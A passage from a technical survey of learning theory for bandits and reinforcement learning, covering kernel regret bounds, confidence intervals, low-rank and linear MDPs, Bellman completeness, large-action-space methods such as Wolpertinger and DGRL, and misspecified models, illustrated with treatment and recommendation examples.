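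In *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026) determined the growth rate of γ_T up to constant factors. The rate is (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d for the squared exponential kernel and T^(d/(2ν+d)) for the Matérn kernel. Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026) note in *Batched Kernelized Bandits* that γ_T·√T can therefore grow at least as fast as T. For instance, with ν = 5/2 and five dimensions, γ_T is of order √T, so the bound is of order T and guarantees nothing.

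A regret of order √(Tγ_T) avoids this problem. For the Matérn kernel, it equals T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), which is the Lipschitz rate when ν = 1. The table gives the value of this expression for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Assumption | Two dimensions | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 100,000 | 534,000 |
| Lipschitz, L = 1 | 31,600 | 316,000 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 7,200 | 100,000 |

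For the squared exponential kernel, √(Tγ_T) is √T times a power of log T. Srinivas and colleagues describe this as a weak dependence on dimension, but the dependence is weak only for very large T. For a million rounds and ten dimensions, √(Tγ_T) is about 15 million even without constants.

### The state of the theory in late 2026

The optimal rate for almost any kernel is now known to be √(Tγ_T), up to logarithmic factors. Algorithms have achieved this rate since 2013. One of the simplest, which Ma and colleagues refine, works in batches. Within each batch, the learner tries the remaining candidates it is most uncertain about, without looking at the rewards. It then discards every candidate whose upper confidence bound is below another's lower confidence bound. Six batches are enough for a million rounds.

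Ma and Scarlett (2026) proved the matching lower bound in October 2026, in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*. They show that for every non-constant continuous kernel on a closed and bounded region, no algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant times √(Tγ_T/log T). Their proof generalizes the argument for unrelated actions. They construct many reward functions, each with its peak at a different action, and make the peaks so low that T trials can't reliably distinguish these functions from one that is zero everywhere. The peaks are about σ√(D/T) high, where D is the number of directions in which T trials could teach the learner something substantial.

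The logarithm in this bound is necessary in general, because with a fixed finite set of actions, γ_T grows like log T but the best possible regret grows only like √T. For Matérn kernels with ν below 2, Ma and Scarlett remove the logarithm and show that the best possible regret is exactly of order √(Tγ_T). For smoother Matérn kernels and the squared exponential, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √(log T), which hardly matters for rough comparisons. *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (Iwazaki, 2026) had already proved the same lower bound for the squared exponential kernel on a sphere.

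Confidence intervals are a harder problem when the learner chooses its own data. If someone fixes the trials in advance and there are N candidate actions, intervals of half-width (B + √(2 log(2N/δ)))·s(a) are wide enough. For an adaptive learner, the known intervals are wider because they have a term that includes γ_T in place of log(2N/δ). In 2021, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi asked whether the extra width is necessary.

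*Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, confidence intervals do need to be wider by a factor of order √γ_T. Its example combines a linear kernel with a periodic one and lets the noise in earlier rounds determine the linear coordinate of each new action. With probability at least 6/11, the prediction for one particular action, chosen before any data are collected, is then wrong by at least a constant times √γ_T standard deviations. A rule such as "two standard deviations" therefore has no general guarantee when the learner has chosen its own trials. The rule is valid if f is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process, because the posterior is then correct however the learner chooses. It is still unknown whether errors this large can occur with a Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone.

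Much recent work concerns GP-UCB. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu, 2023) proves the best upper bound for it, which is of order T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)) for Matérn kernels, up to logarithms. With ν = 5/2 and two dimensions, the exponent is 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best algorithms. Over a million rounds, that is a regret of about 21,500 instead of 7,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) proves a lower bound for GP-UCB that depends on the product of β and the ridge parameter. For the settings that Whitehouse and colleagues use, this lower bound also has an exponent of 0.72, so the gap is due to the algorithm with those settings and not to a loose proof. Whether GP-UCB could be optimal with much less exploration remains open.

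A modified version of GP-UCB does achieve the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the noise is Gaussian with known variance. Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, split each observed reward y into y + ξ and y − ξ, where ξ is artificial noise with the same variance as the real noise. The noise in the two copies is independent, so the learner can choose actions using the first copy and compute narrow intervals from the second. However, each copy has twice the original noise variance. To bound regret over all rounds, they also have to discard poor actions in phases. They report that a 2024 proof of near-optimality for the original GP-UCB appears to be wrong because it treats the noise as independent of the learner's choices.

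GP-UCB has lower regret when the reward function is a typical draw from the Gaussian process than when it is the worst function with a given norm. In *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, Iwazaki (2025) proves that regret in the first case is of order √T·log T for the squared exponential kernel, and √T up to logarithmic factors for Matérn kernels with 2ν + d ≤ ν² and ν > 2. The learner soon concentrates its trials around the best action, where they give much less information than the maximum, γ_T. In two dimensions, the condition requires ν to be at least about 2.73, which is slightly above the popular choice of 5/2.

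### Two kernels on the same data

These theorems all take the kernel as given. To see how much depends on it, suppose a learner has tried one action and observed a noiseless reward of 1, and a second, untried action lies at distance 1. With k(a, a) = 1, the formulas give the second action a mean of μ = k and a standard deviation of s = √(1 − k²), where k is the kernel value between the two actions. Suppose also that the learner regards an action as safe if its two-standard-deviation interval lies above −0.5. SafeOpt, an algorithm for safe exploration, uses such intervals to decide which actions it may try.

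| Kernel | Prediction for the second action | Interval | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.99 | −1.85 to 2.12 | unsafe |
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 2 | 0.88 ± 0.47 | −0.06 to 1.82 | safe |
| Matérn with ν = 1/2, ℓ = 2 | 0.61 ± 0.80 | −0.98 to 2.20 | unsafe |

With the squared exponential kernel, the judgment about the second action changes at a length scale ℓ of about 1.39. The observed reward of 1 doesn't favor a value on either side of this point, because every length scale gives the first action's reward the same prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The designer's choice of ℓ alone therefore determines whether the second action is judged safe.

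An optimistic learner without a safety rule would try the second action in all three cases, because the upper end of that action's interval is above 1. A learner with the safety rule and the short length scale would not try it, so it would not correct an overly cautious prediction.

### What each choice asserts about untried actions

A kernel model contains at least four separate claims about untried actions, and a designer can get one right and another wrong.

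The metric specifies which actions are similar. Doses of 5 and 10 milligrams are as close as doses of 95 and 100 if distance is the difference in milligrams, but much further apart if it is based on the ratio. The learner will predict different side effects from the same records depending on which scale the designer chose. Like a feature map, the metric also determines what the learner ignores. If distance depends only on the dose, one noiseless trial in the morning gives an interval of width 0 for the same dose at night. The kernels in Lee and Javidi (2025), *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization*, depend only on the distance between actions, so with Euclidean distance, a step of a given length counts the same in every direction. For a treatment with a dose and a duration, the designer therefore has to decide how many milligrams are equivalent to a day.

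The length scale ℓ sets how far the reward from one action affects predictions for others. At ℓ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at distance 1 raises the prediction for the second action from 0 to only 0.14. At ℓ = 2, the same reward raises the prediction to 0.88. Far from all the data, the prediction returns to the designer's initial mean, and choosing that mean, usually 0, is another judgment. If the designer had set it to 2, the prediction at ℓ = 0.5 would be 1.86 ± 0.99, and even the learner with the short length scale would classify the second action as safe.

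The smoothness order ν limits how much f can change between tried actions. Suppose the learner has tried every dose on an evenly spaced grid and found them all harmless. If f has norm 1 under a Matérn kernel and is zero at every grid point, then by a bound in Janz and colleagues' paper, it differs from zero between those points by at most a constant times the spacing to the power ν. Wang and Zhang construct narrow bumps whose height follows the same power, so the limit can't be much lower. Making the grid ten times finer therefore reduces the largest possible dip by a factor of about 3 if ν = 1/2, but about 316 if ν = 5/2. A designer who chooses a high order asserts that harm does not appear within a narrow range of doses. This is plausible for many gradual effects, but not for a drug that becomes toxic above a threshold.

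The regret rates also depend on the order of smoothness. Lee and Javidi show that algorithms that only compare nearby actions can match the best rates of kernel methods, up to logarithmic factors, for all six kernel families they study. So in the long run, the worst-case rate depends on local smoothness. But a learner with little data relies heavily on the length scale, as in the two-action example, and its early safety decisions also depend heavily on it.

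The norm bound B limits how much the whole function can vary, as measured by the chosen kernel. Janz and colleagues show that with noiseless data, s(a) is the largest value a function of norm 1 can have at a if it is zero at every tried action. In the two-action example, the smallest-norm function with a reward of 1 at the first action has norm 1. If B is larger than 1, the second reward can therefore differ from its prediction by up to √(B² − 1)·s. An interval of two standard deviations amounts to assuming that B is √5, or about 2.24.

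The kernel also affects whether the assumptions rule out harm. The smallest-norm function with a reward of 1 at the first action and −0.5 at the second has a norm of 3.1 at ℓ = 2 but only 1.2 at ℓ = 0.5. With a bound of B = 2.24, this harmful function is therefore ruled out at ℓ = 2 but allowed at ℓ = 0.5. Someone who chose ℓ = 2 but set B to 4 would also have to call the second action unsafe. The theorems protect the learner only if the true reward function satisfies the bound, whether an engineer or a language model writes the kernel.

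## Theorems for low-rank structure and sequences of decisions

Linear and kernel models need a designer to describe the actions, using features or a distance. A low-rank model instead infers from the rewards which actions are similar. It suits problems in which many users face the same items and the learner has tried only a small fraction of the user-item pairs.

### Filling in a table

Suppose Ana and Ben can each watch two films, and the table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

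| | Film X | Film Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.6 | not tried |

A table has rank 1 if every entry is the product of one number for its row and one number for its column. Suppose a table of users' film ratings has rank 1, and Ana rates film X 0.8 and film Y 0.4. Then Y is worth half as much as X to everyone, so if Ben rates X 0.6, his rating of Y must be 0.3. In a table of rank d, each user and each item has d hidden factors, and an entry is the sum of the d products of matching factors. A bandit learner whose actions are the entries of a 10,000 × 1,000 table of rank 5 has to learn 54,975 numbers instead of 10 million.

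Under rank 1, Ben cannot prefer film Y. If all ratings are positive, every user must put the films in the same order. A higher rank d allows more kinds of taste, but each user's taste must still be a mixture of the same d kinds.

Low rank alone does not make learning easy. A table with a 1 in a single entry and 0 everywhere else has rank 1, and finding the 1 is the needle-in-a-haystack problem again. Many theorems therefore also assume incoherence, which limits how unusual any user or item can be. Measuring it starts with rescaling the users' factors so that the d columns are uncorrelated and have length 1. A user's share is the sum of that user's squared factors, and the incoherence parameter μ is the largest share divided by the average share. It equals 1 if all users have the same share, and 10,000 if only one user out of 10,000 has a nonzero row.

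In a table of patients and drugs, one patient's dangerous allergy to one drug usually raises the rank by one, and the new factor is concentrated on a single entry. A learner that assumes low rank and a small μ will fill in that entry from other patients' reactions, but the assumption fails for the patient who most needs an accurate prediction.

### Decisions in sequence

In a bandit problem, the learner's choice does not affect what it faces next. A Markov decision process (MDP) allows for such effects. In each of H steps, the learner observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward with average R(s, a), and moves to a new state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). For a clinic, the state could be a patient's condition and the action a treatment. The value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a in s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

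Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s' | s, a) · max over a' of Q(s', a'),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Putting any other function f into the right-hand side gives a new function, the Bellman backup of f.

With 1,000 actions and ten steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of actions. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that a learner can avoid an exponential dependence on the number of steps, H, because many of these sequences pass through the same states. It can then learn about states and actions instead of whole sequences.

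States and actions also form a table, with Q(s, a) as its entries. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2020) shows that if this table has low rank, the number of samples needed grows with the larger of the number of states and the number of actions, rather than their product. The learner tries every action in a few anchor states and a few anchor actions in every state. It then fills in the rest by the calculation used for Ben, where Ana and film X were the anchors. *Overcoming the Long Horizon Barrier for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if the table is incoherent, a learner can find suitable anchors without knowledge of the domain, but the number of anchors it needs grows with μ.

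### Linear and low-rank MDPs

A linear MDP places the low-rank assumption on the transitions. It has a known feature map φ(s, a) with d entries, and

P(s' | s, a) = φ(s, a)·ψ(s'), R(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ,

where ψ and θ are unknown. The table of transition probabilities, with a row for each pair of state and action and a column for each next state, then has rank at most d. Substituting these formulas into the Bellman equation shows that Q is also a weighted sum of the features.

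This lets the learner infer both the value of an untried action and its consequences. Suppose that in severe cases treatment A leads to recovery 60% of the time and relapse 40%, while treatment B leads to recovery 80% of the time and relapse 20%. If the features of an untried treatment C are halfway between those of A and B, C must lead to recovery 70% of the time and relapse 30%. Its probability of causing death must be exactly 0, because neither A nor B has ever caused a death.

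If the problem is a linear MDP, the number of episodes a learner needs does not depend on the number of states or actions. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that finding a policy within ε of the best takes SAH³/ε² episodes without structure and d³H⁴/ε² in a linear MDP, up to constants and logarithms. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, and d the dimension of the linear MDP's features.

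In a low-rank MDP, the same factorization holds, but the learner knows only a class of candidate feature maps that contains the true φ. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the best bound so far for its setting, of order H⁵d³A²/ε² times the logarithm of the number of candidate models. It also cites a lower bound of order HdA/ε². The table compares these expressions for a million states, 1,000 actions, ten steps and d = 50, leaving out the factor 1/ε², constants and logarithms.

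| Assumption | Expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No structure | SAH³ | 10¹² |
| Linear MDP, known features | d³H⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁹ |
| Low-rank MDP, upper bound | H⁵d³A² | 1.25 × 10¹⁶ |
| Low-rank MDP, lower bound | HdA | 5 × 10⁵ |

In this example, the guarantee for low-rank MDPs is worse than the guarantee for a learner that assumes no structure, and becomes better only above about 12.5 billion states. The upper and lower bounds are also too far apart to show how much harder the problem becomes when the features must be learned.

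Both low-rank bounds depend on the number of actions, A, because if an untried action's features are unknown, there is no way to determine which tried actions it resembles. Low rank therefore helps much more with a huge number of states than with a huge number of actions. *Low-Rank MDPs with Continuous Action Spaces* (2023) removes the dependence on A by also assuming that the model varies smoothly with the action. The number of samples needed is then polynomial in everything except the degree of smoothness relative to the dimension of the action space, so high-dimensional action spaces remain difficult, as they are for smooth bandits.

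Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, add a safety constraint, which sets a minimum for the expected total of a second quantity called utility. They prove that regret and constraint violation over K rounds both grow no faster than K^(3/4)·A^(3/2), apart from other factors. Their theorem requires the utility to be linear in the same hidden features as the transitions, so it does not cover a harm that depends on anything else. Its measure of violation is also lenient. A surplus of utility in one round can offset a shortfall in another, and the total leaves out the extra trajectories that the algorithm uses to learn features, each of which ends in a random action. With ten steps, these make up 20 of every 21 trajectories, and a hospital could not leave the patients in them out of its own count.

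### Bellman rank

Some theories assume low rank in the learner's errors. Steier credits Jiang and colleagues with one of the first such measures, Bellman rank, which is defined for a class of candidate value functions. Each of the H steps has a table, with a row for each policy the learner could follow up to that step and a column for each candidate. Each entry is the average gap between the candidate and its Bellman backup, over the states the policy reaches, when the learner then takes the actions the candidate rates highest. The Bellman rank is the largest rank among these H tables.

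If the rank is d, then d suitable policies determine all the other rows. A candidate with zero average error under those d policies has zero average error under every policy, so the learner can reject bad candidates without following most policies. But a candidate with zero average error can still make predictions that are too high for some patients and too low for others. Huang and colleagues note that low Bellman rank includes low-rank MDPs as a special case, and that algorithms for such general classes usually cannot be run efficiently.

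### Why a richer class can be worse

Many practical algorithms learn values by repeated regression. They take a current estimate, compute its Bellman backup at the states and actions in the data, fit a new function to the results, and repeat the process with that function. In a linear bandit, the learner's class only needs to contain the true reward function. Jiang and Xie explain that for repeated regression, the class must also contain the backup of every function in it. This condition is called Bellman completeness.

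Without it, the estimates can grow without limit even if the data are unlimited and the class contains the true value function, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1996. Suppose two states both lead to the second one and there are no rewards, so all true values are 0. The only feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so a weight of 0 gives the true values exactly. If the current weight is w and each later step is discounted by a factor of 0.9, the backup is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w in both states. With equal data from each state, the best-fitting new weight is 1.08w. After 50 repetitions, a weight of 1 grows to about 47, and the second state's estimated value to about 94.

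When completeness holds for a linear class, the learner can predict an untried action's long-run value from its features, as a linear bandit algorithm predicts an action's reward. Jiang and Xie show that these estimates can be accurate even for a policy whose actions never appear in the data, provided the data cover the same directions in feature space.

Enlarging the class can break completeness. Suppose all rewards are 0 and the class contains only constant functions. The backup of a constant is another constant, so the class is complete. Adding a feature that marks relapse lets a candidate give relapse its own value. The backup of that candidate assigns different values to treatments that lead to relapse at different rates, but the class has no feature for this difference, so it is no longer complete. A designer who adds a feature so that the learner can represent a harm may also have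 to add features for whatever leads to that harm.

In ordinary regression, enlarging the function class never makes the best fit worse. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls the lack of monotonicity a major drawback because modern learners use neural networks with billions of parameters, where selecting features by hand may be hopeless. Linear MDPs do not have this problem, since the backup of any function is linear in the original features. The paper studies another monotone assumption, that for every policy, the value of taking an action and then following that policy is linear in the features.

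### Computation with large action sets

A learner may have enough data to find a good policy but no practical way to compute it. Under linear Bellman completeness, a polynomial number of samples was already known to suffice. Computing the policy is difficult partly because the usual bonus for uncertain actions is not linear in the features, so adding it to the reward breaks completeness. An earlier algorithm that avoided this problem took time exponential in the number of actions.

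*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for large or infinite action sets when each action leads to one fixed next state, though starting states and rewards can be random. For each step, the algorithm finds a small set of policies whose feature vectors can be combined to produce those of every other policy. Data from these policies are enough to estimate the values of all the rest. The algorithm searches over actions only to find the one with the highest weighted sum of features in a given state. This search is easy for the front page but can be hard for other sets of permitted actions. Whether an efficient algorithm exists for random transitions and large action sets remains open.

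Ke and colleagues also assume fixed transitions. Their algorithm takes any action whose features the data do not yet cover. Once all actions in a state are covered, it permanently fixes its choice there. This keeps old data valid, because later policy changes cannot alter the returns that the data describe. An untried action can count as covered if its features resemble combinations of those already tried, and the algorithm then never tries it just to gather information. Regret over T episodes is of order √(d²H⁶T), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 50 and H = 10 steps, this falls below the largest possible regret, HT, only after 25 million episodes.

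Huang and colleagues reduce computation for low-rank MDPs by evaluating the current policy in each round instead of searching for the best one. Evaluation requires H − 1 ordinary regressions with an error of order ε²/H². The best known regression-based search needs an error of order ε²/A^(2H), and with A = 1,000 actions and H = 10 steps, A^(2H) is 10⁶⁰. A practical variant of their method beat existing methods in most tests on standard control tasks.

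If only the best policy's values are linear, the problem is much harder. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a polynomial number of samples can be enough in cases where no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, assume linear values for a larger set of policies, each of which picks the action with the highest weighted sum of features. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in this set is still NP-hard, even with two actions per state, so the difficulty does not come from a large action set.

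Some stronger hardness results depend on a hypothesis that has since been refuted. In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) showed that computing time must be exponential in the number of features and steps if the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Karimi and Tan's exponential bound for policies that choose actions at random also depends on it, as does a bound in the 2022 paper. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it again a day later. Both algorithms are deterministic, so they also refute the randomized version.

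The three exponential-time arguments are therefore no longer a reason to expect these problems to need so much computation. The results that assume only that NP differs from P or RP still stand, so we still shouldn't expect a polynomial-time algorithm. The refutations also don't help in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

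### Choosing actions through an embedding

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate values and choose actions, usually without such guarantees. Steier warns that applying the bounds for linear MDPs to arbitrary neural-network features can make people overconfident. Practitioners still need structure when there are too many actions to score one by one, and they often get it from an embedding, which represents each action as a point in space.

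*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015) introduced Wolpertinger, an influential early method. One network, the actor, maps the state to a point in the embedding, which usually doesn't match any real action. The method then retrieves the k actions nearest to that point, and a second network, the critic, estimates their values. The learner takes the action with the highest estimate.

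Scoring several neighbours protects against a bad action that lies near good ones. In Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' model, each neighbour is bad with probability p. A bad neighbour's value is c below that of the proposed point, while the other neighbours' values are spread evenly within b of the proposed point's value. If p = 0.2, b = 1 and c = 10, the chosen action falls short of the highest possible value by 3 on average when one neighbour is scored, but by only 0.23 when ten are. This calculation assumes that the critic scores every neighbour correctly. If the bad action is untried, the critic has to estimate its value from other actions, and may well score it highly because its neighbours are good.

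Wolpertinger's performance depended on how well the embedding matched the task. Considering only the nearest action (k = 1) was enough for balancing a pole on a cart with a million possible forces, and for choosing among about a million 20-step plans in a grid world, where many plans were equally good. But with k = 1 the learner failed on a simulated recommender with 13,138 items. Certain states required an item that was rarely useful elsewhere, so nearby items were a poor guide. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggested learning the embedding so that badly placed actions could move. *Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026) uses learned embeddings in this way for optimization problems on graphs.

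Wolpertinger has to store a point for every action, which is impossible for the largest problems. *Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with Distance-Guided Reinforcement Learning (DGRL), which handles actions made of many components, such as order quantities for many products. The actor again proposes a point, and DGRL samples a few dozen actions whose components all lie within a fixed distance of it. The critic then picks the best one. To train the actor, DGRL samples more actions around the proposal and moves the proposal towards their average, giving far more weight to those the critic rates highly. If two equally good actions lie on either side of a bad one, this can move the proposal towards the bad one.

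Hoppe and colleagues tested DGRL on mazes, film recommendations, job scheduling and inventory, with up to 10³⁶ actions. It beat the earlier methods by up to 66% in mazes. On a large recommender task, it earned 147% more reward than DNC, a 2024 method that searches along one component at a time. DGRL took about 3 milliseconds per step with either 3,125 or 50⁵⁰ actions, whereas Wolpertinger ran out of memory at 10¹⁰.

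These results show that a learner can find good actions in an enormous set, but they are weak evidence that its predictions are accurate for most of that set. A billion trials would cover at most one in 10²⁷ of the 10³⁶ actions, and the critic could be wrong about almost all the others without lowering the score. The guarantee that training improves the actor also requires the values of actions to change smoothly with the distance between them. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover their recommender, where the films' numbering is unrelated to their value. The trained policy also depends on how the actions are laid out. In further maze tests, DGRL failed when the same options were shuffled after training.

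## Theorems for assumptions that are wrong or unknown

The guarantees so far assume realizability, meaning that the designer's class of reward functions contains the true one. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, object that this is "never true in practice". A designer can more plausibly claim that some function in the class predicts every action's true reward to within ε. Even then, if there are many features, the learner may have to try almost every action to find one within about ε of the best, or else accept a loss many times larger than ε.

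### How a good fit can hide the best action

In 2019, Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang published results suggesting that good features are not enough for efficient reinforcement learning. Lattimore and colleagues adapt the core of their argument to a noiseless bandit problem in which the learner must return an action that is worse than the best by less than a tolerance δ.

1. Choose feature lists of length 1 that are nearly orthogonal, so that φ(a)·φ(b) lies between −c and c for any two different actions. In d dimensions, at most d lists can be exactly orthogonal, but at least about exp((d−1)c²/8) can be nearly orthogonal.
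2. Set c = ε/δ. Give one action a the reward δ and all others the reward 0. A linear model with weights θ = δ·φ(a) predicts exactly δ for a. For any other action b it predicts δ·φ(a)·φ(b), which lies between −ε and ε. The model therefore fits every reward to within ε.
3. The same construction works whichever action has the reward. Knowing the features and ε rules out no action, so the learner faces the needle in a haystack again and has to query about half the actions on average.

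With d = 401 and a tolerance of 2ε, c is 1/2 and the formula gives about 268,000 actions, so the learner needs about 134,000 queries. Such features are easy to produce by drawing the lists at random. The product φ(a)·φ(b) is then typically about 0.05 in size, and a value above 0.5 would be ten standard deviations from zero, so there is almost certainly no such value among the 36 billion pairs of actions.

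Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, limit what the result implies by noting that random features contain no information about the rewards. When the needle has reward 1, random features can fit it to within ε if ε√d is at least √(8 log K). For a million actions and ε = 0.1, about 11,000 random features are enough. But if ε√d is at most 1/100, a learner can find an action within 1/4 of the best in 3d·log(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials. With 100 features and ε = 0.001, that is about 2,800 trials, however many actions there are.

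A few features can achieve a small error only if they are informative. Therefore, even if a model predicts every reward to within 0.1, we can infer little about whether it can find good actions unless we also know how many features it uses.

### Accepting a larger error

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that, for any feature map, a learner can avoid the long search if it tolerates a loss of order ε√d. It decides which actions to query before it sees any rewards. For a probability distribution ρ over actions, let

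G = Σ ρ(a)·φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ,

and let g(ρ) be the largest value of φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(b) over all actions b. This number is proportional to the variance of the least reliable prediction when the learner samples from ρ. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the smallest possible g(ρ) is exactly d. A value of at most 2d is possible with a distribution on no more than 4d·log log d + 16 actions. The learner queries each of these once, fits a linear model by least squares with weights ρ, and returns the action with the highest prediction.

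Each observed reward equals the value of the best linear function plus an error of at most ε. The prediction for action b multiplies each error by ρ(a)·φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a), and the absolute values of these multipliers sum to at most √(2d). The linear function itself is off by at most ε at b, so the prediction is wrong by at most ε(1 + √(2d)). The learner may overestimate the action it returns and underestimate the best one, each by up to this amount, so it loses at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

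For d = 401, about 2,900 queries are enough for any tolerance above 58.6ε. Whether this is useful depends on ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.06 when ε is 0.001, but only at most 0.59 when ε is 0.01.

The two theorems leave a wide gap at this dimension. The lower bound falls from 134,000 queries for a loss of 2ε to about 130 for 3ε and fewer than four for 5ε, so it doesn't show that a learner must accept a loss close to 58.6ε. For large d, however, the loss does depend on √d. With K actions, the construction forces a loss of ε√((d−1)/(8 log K)) on any learner that has not yet found the needle.

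When rewards are noisy and the learner plays for T rounds, a version of this method has regret of order √(dT·log(KT)) + ε√d·T·log T. The second term grows at least in proportion to T, so more data cannot remove it.

The standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits can do much worse when the available actions change over time. Suppose the weights of treatments A and B are 1/2 and −1/2, and for a long time the learner can give only one of them at 1% strength, with features (0.01, 0) or (0, 0.01). The linear model predicts rewards of 0.005 and −0.005. If the true rewards are −0.005 and 0.005, so that each prediction is off by ε = 0.01, the learner's estimates of the two weights have the wrong signs. The learner must then choose between doing nothing and an action with features (2, 1), which has a true reward of 1/2 but an estimated reward of −1/2. After enough trials at low strength, the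 confidence interval for this action's reward lies entirely below zero, so the learner does nothing in every remaining round.

Lattimore and colleagues repair the algorithm by widening each interval to allow for the possible effect of such errors. The designer has to supply ε, the largest error over all actions, including those nobody has tried.

### Why prediction on average is easier

In supervised learning, the same misspecification does little harm. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, then under mild conditions least squares with n examples has a mean squared error of order d/n + ε², in which the ε² term is not multiplied by d.

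The needle example shows why. Suppose a model predicts a reward of 0 for all 268,000 actions, but one has a reward of 2ε. The root-mean-square error over all actions is about 0.004ε, so the model would pass almost any test of average accuracy, yet it misses the only action worth choosing. Unlike a supervised learner, a bandit learner chooses the cases it is judged on, and it needs accurate predictions for the best action in particular. It also tends to choose actions whose rewards it overestimates. Good performance on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a model's highest-rated untried action is good.

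### Errors in proportion to the loss

In place of the uniform measure ε, Liu and colleagues use one that allows larger errors for worse actions. A function f is a ρ-gap-adjusted approximation of the true rewards μ if, for every action,

|f(a) − μ(a)| ≤ ρ·(μ* − μ(a)),

where ρ is now a number below 1. If the best treatment has a reward of 0.8 and ρ is 0.1, the model can be wrong by 0.05 about a treatment with reward 0.3, but only by 0.01 about one with reward 0.7.

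Under this condition, regret can again grow like √T, up to logarithmic factors, even though the model is wrong. The extra regret from misspecification in a round is at most ρ times that round's regret, so it shrinks as the learner improves. LinUCB achieves this rate without knowing ρ if ρ is at most of order 1/(d√log T). An algorithm that eliminates poor actions in phases allows ρ up to 1/(16√d) for any number of rounds.

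These limits are strict. With 100 features, 1/(16√d) is about 0.006, so if rewards differ by at most 1, no prediction can be wrong by more than about 0.006. The uniform theorem would still allow a loss of about 0.19 per round in that case, so the new condition improves the guarantee. But not every ρ below 1 is small enough. The needle problem with d = 401 and a tolerance of 2ε satisfies the gap-adjusted condition with ρ = 1/2 and still takes 134,000 queries.

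The definition also makes a strong assumption, which is that it permits no error at the best action. Liu and colleagues prove that the model must have the same best action as the true rewards and must predict its value exactly. A weaker version lets the model be wrong by a constant but still requires the best action to be the same.

Suppose treatment A has a reward of 0.6, treatment B has a reward of 0.5, and the two together have a reward of −1. Under the gap-adjusted condition, an additive model has to predict exactly 0.6 for A and at least 0.4 for B, so it predicts at least 1 for the combination. No ρ below 1 permits an error that large. The gap-adjusted theorems therefore do not protect against an unexpected harmful interaction between treatments that are good separately. They apply when the model is inaccurate about poor actions but still predicts that they are poor.

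### When misspecified kernels avoid the penalty

For kernel models with information gain γ_T and model error ε, Bogunovic and Krause proved in 2021 that regret over T rounds is of order γ_T·√T + ε√γ_T·T, up to logarithms. With the Matérn kernel of order 5/2 in five dimensions, √γ_T is about 32 for a million rounds, so an error of 0.01 could add about 0.32 to the regret per round, ignoring constants.

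Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, show that this amplification is often avoidable. Their algorithm starts with a single region containing all actions. When a region has enough trials for its size, the algorithm splits it by halving each side and fits a separate kernel model in each part. Errors in one region then cannot distort predictions in another. The regret is of order √(γ_T·T) + εT, up to logarithmic factors, so in the example the regret due to misspecification falls from about 0.32 to 0.01 per round.

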